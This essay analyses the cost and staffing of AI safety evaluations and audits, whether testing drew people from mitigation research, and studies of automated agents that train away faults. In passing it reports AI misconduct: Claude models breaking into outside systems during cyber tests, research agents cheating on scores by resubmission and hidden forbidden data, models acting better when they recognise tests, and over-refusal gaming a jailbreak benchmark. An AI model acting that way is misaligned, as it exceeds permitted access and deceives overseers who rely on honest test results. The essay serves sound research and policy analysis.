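Much of this cost is fixed, so small teams that run few evaluations pay more for each one. Suppose safe testing requires two extra engineers at $286,000 each, the lowest salary METR advertises for such work. An organisation that runs 50 evaluations a year would pay about $11,000 extra for each, and one that runs five would pay about $114,000. The incidents may therefore push cyber testing towards a few large evaluators, even if many smaller groups have good ideas for tests.

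### What a reliable result costs

Testing agents has become expensive even when nothing goes wrong. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a public leaderboard for which testing nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000. Most of the benchmarks covered ordinary abilities such as coding and web browsing, and each combination was attempted only once. Running everything eight times to measure the agents' consistency would cost about $320,000.

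On older benchmarks made of short questions, evaluators can cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order, because most of the questions add little information. For agents, the best known method cuts it only by a factor of between 2 and 3.5, because every task is a long session and its result varies from one attempt to the next. Some tests of AI research ability also require the agent to train models, and the computing for these can hardly be reduced at all.

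Low-budget tests may miss the most important results. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." This agrees with AISI's results on its simulated networks, where models succeeded only with very large token budgets.

The Hugging Face article argues that academics, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits. That is plausible for a university group, which might have to choose between paying for one good evaluation and funding a student. It is less convincing for the AI Security Institute, since $320,000 is under 1% of its annual budget and it describes its funding and computing resources as substantial.

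Some of the cost is waste. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent scored 40% for $1,577 while another scored 42% for $171. On a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks as originally written. According to the article, companies, academics, auditors and journalists also keep paying separately for overlapping tests because hardly anyone publishes full records of the results. Sharing those records would let the existing evaluators get more done, though publishing the details of a dangerous-capability test could help attackers or let developers train their models on it.

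### What the law will ask for

How large the shortage appears depends on whether the standard is what safety would require, what the law requires or what somebody will pay for. Safety work could use almost any number of evaluators, as the hypothetical suites showed. The law requires far fewer, and that number is easier to estimate.

Europe's code of practice and Illinois's coming audit law both call for outside evaluators. The table assumes that 5 to 15 companies need an audit, the range expected by the chairs who led the drafting of the European code. It compares the staff needed if each audit is the size of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, which comes to two FTE-years, with the staff needed to keep a team of six at each company all year.

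| Companies | Six people for four months | Six people all year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 FTEs | 30 FTEs |
| 15 | 30 FTEs | 90 FTEs |

METR and Apollo had about 50 FTEs between them in September 2025. The shorter audits would have required 20% to 60% of those staff, and year-round teams at 15 companies would have required nearly twice as many people as the two organisations had. If regulators asked for a four-month assessment of each of 100 models, auditors would need 200 FTEs. Existing auditors could probably meet a narrow reading of the law but not a demanding one, though these figures are rough because an audit could be much smaller than Apollo's pilot and other firms can enter the market.

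METR itself doubts that evaluations are ready for this role. In an August advert, it acknowledged that it does not yet run them with the consistency, scale and speed that formal rules would need. METR says one time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 attempts could in theory finish in a day, but software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to review the attempts that look like cheating. As of early September, METR had still not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warned that limited capacity prevents it from covering every important model.

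A regulator can't treat a missing result that way. If a law requires an outside test before release and the evaluator is busy, either the release has to wait or the company finds a less careful evaluator.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that demand for audits should grow, but that asking for more than good auditors can supply encourages corner-cutting. They want funders to pay for regular public estimates of how much auditing capacity exists and how fast it is growing. Without such estimates, legislators can't easily tell how much auditing a law can realistically require.

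Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the non-profit AVERI to promote independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce also contributed to the paper, and their employers could benefit from the market it proposes. But the paper also requests a public count of auditors, which could prove the contributors wrong.

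### Who counts as a qualified auditor

Auditing an AI company takes more kinds of expertise than testing a model's capabilities. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed AVERI's case for auditing whole companies instead of individual models. Such an audit covers how a company protects its models from theft, how it uses them internally and how its managers make safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues expect large audit firms to work with specialist evaluators, since few organisations employ experts in all these subjects.

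No accepted qualification exists for this work, so any count of qualified auditors depends on how "qualified" is defined. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate, with specialist ones for fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They also suggest training academics, including graduate students, who have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income. This could enlarge the field fairly quickly, although an academic who has tested published models may have no experience investigating a company.

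Independence rules would shrink the supply of evaluators. The paper recommends waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. These would reduce the conflicts of interest that critics complain about, but they would also delay the hiring of people from AI companies, who often know where to look for problems. Auditors may also refuse the riskiest jobs because a lawsuit could cost them far more than their fee. The paper suggests legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, with limits so that somebody remains liable if a bad audit leads to harm.

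Adding auditors would not make the strongest audits feasible. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the next requires more access and less trust in the company's statements. At the top two, auditors would have to establish that the company had not hidden anything important, such as a model or training run. Brundage and colleagues consider these two levels technically out of reach for now and call for research on methods such as accounting for all of a company's computing power. Researchers who develop those methods would help more than the same number doing today's audits.

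### People, skill, access or money

A lack of money plausibly explained the shortage in 2024, when Apollo found that few customers had a reason to pay. That explanation is less plausible now for the leading evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest an average of at least $400 million a year. If half of that went to staff at $500,000 each, including overheads, it would cover 400 people, several times as many as METR and Apollo had in 2025.

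Companies may still spend on the wrong things from the public's point of view. A developer has an obvious reason to pay for an audit of its own model, but less reason to pay for timing people on long tasks, because its competitors could use the results too. This makes Apollo's request that governments fund building tests, and research on how to build them, stronger than a general request for more money.

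METR's recruitment suggests that experienced people are scarcer than willing applicants, at least for the work it does. In March 2026, METR (2026) advertised for technical staff at base salaries from about $286,000 to $503,000, and offered much more to exceptional researchers. METR says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI companies. It was mainly hiring engineers and others who could run evaluations quickly and reliably, and put less emphasis on research science. In another advert, it asked for an engineer with at least eight years of experience to maintain computing systems. Both adverts were still online in June.

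Employers emphasise in job adverts how badly they need people, and one advert may fill several posts. METR's salaries are better evidence, since it has to pay them. They are consistent with a field that many newcomers want to enter, as Hobbhahn found in 2023, but where people who can run a difficult evaluation without supervision have offers from richer employers. Training another hundred newcomers would not relieve that shortage for a few years, and might worsen it at first by taking up experienced people's time.

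Government institutes compete for the same people but offer lower pay. Even METR's lowest advertised salary for these posts is well above the £145,000 at the top of AISI's published pay bands. AISI has also had to recruit outside machine learning. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the institute was looking for experts on criminals' use of AI. Australia opened its own AI security centre in 2026, according to The New York Times, so another government is now looking for similar staff.

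Access to models is a separate problem from staffing, because a company can solve it without anyone hiring more evaluators. For METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, another version without safeguards, and the model's private written reasoning, which was considerably more than evaluators got for GPT-4. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, and OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions and considered the arrangement an excellent step forward, but it told readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

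The remedy therefore differs by evaluator. A university group may need money for computing and access to unreleased models. AISI already has priority access to leading models, so better pay would probably help it more than further access. METR seems to need both experienced engineers to build and run its evaluations and deeper access to models, since some questions can't be answered from outside however many engineers it has.

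Brundage argues in *The Bread and Butter Problem in AI Policy* that the people who work on AI safety and security are spread too thinly over a growing number of companies, models and products. New people have joined, but the industry has grown faster. He considers reducing the workload by merging some AI projects or slowing development, so that the same experts have longer to examine each system. He does not firmly endorse either, since a merged project might advance faster and less competition could have other drawbacks. AI might also automate some of the safety work.

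Tests would be much easier to build if AI development were slower. If time horizons doubled every 262 days instead of every 131, a team that took 18 months to build a new suite would have to allow for them to grow fourfold instead of eighteenfold.

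## Did evaluations take people and money from mitigation research?

Evaluations have probably drawn some experienced researchers away from mitigation, but there is little evidence that they drew many people or much money. People and money were diverted only if they would otherwise have gone to mitigation. That excludes, for example, an evaluator who would have stayed at a software company, or a grant from a security budget that would not have funded mitigation.

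Evaluation teams may instead have recruited newcomers who would otherwise have done no safety work, or taught people skills they later took into mitigation. Both can happen while evaluations also draw people away from mitigation. Suppose 100 people become evaluators, 25 of whom would otherwise have worked on mitigation. If 15 of the other 75 later move into mitigation, it eventually has 10 fewer people than it would have had. But the loss could be much larger if the 25 are senior. If each would have supervised two newcomers who could find no other mentor, mitigation also loses those 50 newcomers, for an initial loss of 75 people.

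### Where evaluators came from

Public evidence on evaluators' careers consists mostly of individual cases. Paul Christiano is the most obvious example of someone who may have been drawn away from mitigation research, since he did alignment research at OpenAI and eventually joined the American testing institute. But in between he ran the organisation that created ARC Evals, so he was involved in evaluations before he joined the institute. The British institute also hired from the big AI companies, but two of its leaders, Jade Leung and Adam Beaumont, came from governance and intelligence work. Two of Apollo Research's founders have since moved from evaluations to interpretability research at Goodfire.

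The MATS survey of its winter 2023-24 scholars has some data on newcomers. Allowing for overlapping answers, between 24% and 37% of them would otherwise have done independent alignment research. If junior evaluators were like these scholars, evaluation jobs diverted at most about a third of them from mitigation research. The true figure would be lower, because some of that independent research would have been on evaluations or interpretability.

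A mitigation team that lost a junior candidate to an evaluator could also hire another of the many capable applicants Hobbhahn described in 2023. There was no such surplus of experienced research leads, so evaluations most plausibly drew people from mitigation at the senior level, where a few moves matter and headcounts are least informative.

Without evaluations, people already in the field may have been more likely to work on interpretability than on mitigation. MATS cut interpretability's share when it made room for evaluations and control. The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety*, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, also support this. Six of the 17 experts favoured interpretability, four favoured black-box evaluations, and four wanted more work on governance. Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt thought more effort should go into evaluations relative to interpretability. Cotra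 believed evaluations could provide up to 85% of what was needed, while interpretability might provide everything but depended on breakthroughs that could come too late. Evan Hubinger disagreed because he thought only interpretability could completely rule out deception by a model.

Few of these experts treated testing as competing with work to solve the problem. Eight considered technical solutions important for preventing a catastrophe, and five of those eight emphasised thorough safety tests. Greenblatt wanted researchers to check whether AI systems could get around the measures meant to control them, and to build better measures. The interviewer warned that the sample might not represent the field. But the interviews show that when the hiring began, some respected researchers wanted more evaluations for reasons other than the available jobs.

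### Most of the growth came from elsewhere

Diversion to evaluations matters less if mitigation research can draw on a growing supply of people, and the conference data suggest that it can. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at the three big machine-learning conferences involved a tracked safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers with full text available did. The number of papers with such involvement grew thirtyfold, while the number without it grew from 4 to 804.

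The compilers estimate that their search missed about 10% of the links to safety organisations. Correcting for that would raise the count from 150 to about 167, which hardly changes the result. Most of the growth came from university groups and others with no visible connection to the organisations and funders usually blamed for favouring evaluations. Open Philanthropy, by far the most frequently credited philanthropic funder, is acknowledged in only 120 of the 2,328 papers across all years.

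However, the number of papers is a poor measure of how many skilled researchers work on mitigation. The compilers did not score papers by how much they reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and acknowledge that some papers address narrow problems. A hundred more papers on standard jailbreak defences would not replace one person who could lead a project on supervising AI systems more capable than people. The outside growth is therefore good evidence that evaluations did not stop mitigation research from expanding, but weaker evidence that the hardest mitigation problems had enough researchers.

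The same data put a rough limit on how much published mitigation work was lost. If all 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations had been about mitigation instead, there would have been 937 mitigation papers rather than 882, an increase of 6%. Adding all 286 red-teaming papers would make the increase 39%, but that assumes every red-teamer would otherwise have built defences, and that the defences would have been as good without the attacks. Monitoring, which counts as mitigation, also grew from almost nothing, to 53 papers, nearly as many as dangerous-capability evaluations.

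### Where the money would otherwise have gone

Governments supplied much of the money for evaluations, and would often otherwise have spent it on another security programme. The British budget package of October 2026, for example, included £120 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI) and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to AFP. The government presented both as protection against cyber, biological and other threats. A minister who rejected the funding for AISI could easily have spent the money on a second laboratory or returned it to the Treasury.

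Britain was also paying for mitigation research while it built its testing institute, AISI. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that ARIA, a government agency for ambitious research, announced £59 million for its Safeguarded AI project in 2024. That amount is nearly equal to AISI's budget for a year.

Philanthropic money is easier to move between the two kinds of work. According to Transformer, Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Three grants of $5 million, the top of the typical range in its 2025 call for evaluations, would exceed that, though the range doesn't show how much it gave in total. In the grant records described earlier, about $19 million of the $96.7 million for evaluations, or a fifth, came from outside the governments that set up testing bodies. Nearly all of that was spread over two years, at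 about $10 million a year. The records are incomplete, but they suggest that evaluations diverted at most several million dollars of philanthropic money a year. That would still be a serious loss for a field whose largest philanthropic funder spent $12 million on alignment and oversight.

Evaluations and mitigation research compete most visibly when one fund pays for both. The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025, offering £50,000 to £200,000 per project for tools, evaluations and mitigations (AISI, *Grants*). A grant for a new evaluation can therefore displace a mitigation project in the same competition. AISI's first grant scheme funded 20 projects on making society more resilient to AI failures and misuse, which is neither evaluation nor mitigation research in the usual sense.

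### AISI's move into mitigation

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best example of an evaluation body that expanded into mitigation. In 2025, its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* described a year spent building evaluations and announced that the institute would expand its research on reducing the risks it had measured. The institute was hiring for three teams, which work on safeguards against misuse, control of AI systems that may be trying to evade supervision, and alignment.

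The largest result so far is the Alignment Project, an international grant programme that AISI leads. Its call, the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, sought work to "develop mitigations" to risks from misaligned AI, either by stopping such systems from taking dangerous actions or by designing systems that do not attempt them. The project started in the summer of 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

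The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says the first round made over 60 grants, each between £50,000 and £1 million. The average is about £450,000. Recipients can also get computing power and regular advice from AISI's alignment researchers. At a hypothetical £100,000 a year for each researcher, £27 million would pay for 270 years of work, more than AISI's 100 or so technical staff do in two and a half years. The £27 million is about three times what Open Philanthropy spent on alignment and oversight in 2024.

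Some of that money might have reached mitigation research anyway, since Anthropic and OpenAI already employ alignment researchers and could have made grants themselves. But AISI was well placed to assemble the coalition because it was a government institute with technical staff and working relationships with the companies, and it had acquired both largely through testing. This supports the view that evaluations work helped later mitigation research.

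The government promised a second round of the programme for the summer of 2026, but by August the AI Security Institute's website said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it promised other academic grants. Two months later the government allocated another £120 million to the institute. Ministers may find it easier to justify money for testing, which produces results they can use quickly, than for alignment research that could take years. The institute was still recruiting for both in October 2026, when it listed two of its eight vacancies under "Risks", two under "Solutions" and the rest under other teams.

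AISI's red team sits under "Solutions", although red-teaming mostly produces findings about a model. Developers can use those findings to build better defences. The UK government reports that the time the team needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a fortyfold increase. Every system AISI tested could still be bypassed. The UK government credits AISI's evaluations with strengthening safeguards in real systems, which is plausible because companies fix the faults it reports. But companies also run their own red teams, so AISI deserves only some of the credit for the fortyfold improvement.

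Apollo Research has moved in the same direction on a smaller scale. It began as an evaluator, but much of its 2025 paper with OpenAI is about training models not to scheme. The effect of this training is hard to measure because models can behave better when they recognise a test. A model that schemes less after training may be less inclined to scheme, or it may be better at recognising tests. Apollo's experience with evaluations is useful here because researchers need to distinguish these explanations to know whether the mitigation worked.

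### Tests as training targets

Researchers can also use a good test to develop a mitigation, by measuring a fault, changing how the model is trained, and measuring again. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an AI agent that does this with little human help and reduced faults such as political bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five months later, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) applied the idea to ten faults, including deception, jailbreaks, privacy violations and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

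For each fault, they chose three to five benchmarks and a small open model that did badly on them. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent used all five agents' scores to choose what to try next. The agents could not see the test questions, train on benchmark data or copy answers from a more capable model. A monitor checked their code before each run.

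The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, so an agent scores zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 0% of three gaps scores zero, while one that closes 50% of each scores 50%.

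Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reported that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Most of the improvements also appeared in tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

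The methods had larger side effects than the headline results show. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a statistically significant drop in the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But the samples were so small that a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Instruction-following declined in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

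### How cheap was the mitigation?

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the chips they trained on. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for the maximum eight hours on one idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours.

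The comparison was unequal because the 28 researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault, and the highest of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. Comparing averages with best results can also exaggerate the difference. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs and six people's ideas closed 20% on average, but the best automated method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the results.

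In a setup closer to commercial practice, they also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten faults, using about 2,400 training examples. The released model, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The 65% figure probably overstates the improvement, since Sonnet 5 used the same kind of audit to choose between its attempts.

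### Good tests as the scarce input

If these results hold up, mitigating a well-measured fault may soon take less work than building the tests for it. The most useful new recruit to safety research would then often be someone who can build tests. To build their tests, Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for every candidate benchmark. For 30 to 50 benchmarks, that is about 750 to 1,250 responses, not counting those for rejected candidates.

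They also showed that agents scored on too few tests can produce methods that don't work on other tests. They gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes, such as a web page. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the agents had not seen, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no average difference on tests the teams had not been scored on.

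The jailbreak experiment also showed why a safety test needs a second test alongside it, since the easiest way to refuse more harmful requests is to refuse more of everything. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for those that passed, so a developer that looked only at the main score would have chosen a method that failed. In the worst case, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the check required 58%.

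More attempts against the same benchmarks may not help much either. Petri scores behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' rankings scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The second half of the search apparently made the model better at the benchmarks without making it more honest in conversation. On prompt injection, the winner did slightly better than the middle method, 2.1 against 2.5. Chen and colleagues compared only four methods for each of two faults, so the result is tentative but worth investigating further.

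Cheap automated mitigation strengthens the case for more propensity and safeguard evaluations but does little for dangerous-capability tests. The ten faults are tendencies, and nearly all the benchmarks measure how a model behaves when it could behave better. A test in a simulated corporate network measures how well a model can attack. Developers can use the result to decide when to add protection, but it gives them little to train towards unless they want to remove the ability altogether.

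### The failures nobody can measure yet

The agents may also have succeeded because the faults were easy. Chen and colleagues studied faults that already had public benchmarks, and accepted a model only if it started with a score between 0.05 and 0.9 on each. These rules are sensible for an experiment, but they exclude rare failures. The benchmarks averaged about 200 examples. If a model does something terrible once in 10,000 conversations, a test of that size has only a 2% chance of catching it, so an agent would have nothing to improve.

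Some dangerous behaviour may also appear only after a model has worked independently for days. If each attempt needed a two-day test instead of half an hour of training and a quick score, five agents would need 60 days to try 150 methods. Chen and colleagues expect such slow testing to hold back alignment progress relative to capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how companies make models better at long jobs.

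The incidents of 2026 support this reading. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It needed an incident to learn which test to write, and has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking puzzle with no solution inside the permitted targets. An automated researcher could use such a test to start looking for a fix.

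The agents could also add to the problem by cheating. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and in others it disguised forbidden training data. None of the methods that the study reported came from cheating, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder could manipulate the test to make a mitigation look successful.

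Measurement and mitigation are hard to separate on the most difficult problems. The AI Security Institute (AISI) expects current methods of control to stop working reliably once AI systems become too capable for human auditors to follow. Alignment methods for such systems will need tests that do not depend on people labelling the right answers, and AISI lists designing those tests among its open research problems. Somebody designing them would count as an evaluator in one dataset and an alignment researcher in another.

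Both readings can therefore be right about different failures, and the loss from any diversion would have depended on which researchers moved. Someone who left a job adjusting models to do better on existing safety benchmarks is becoming easy to replace, perhaps for a few dollars an hour. A researcher who can find a failure that no benchmark covers and work out how to prevent it is much harder to replace, and losing a few such people to routine pre-release tests would be worse than losing dozens of the others.
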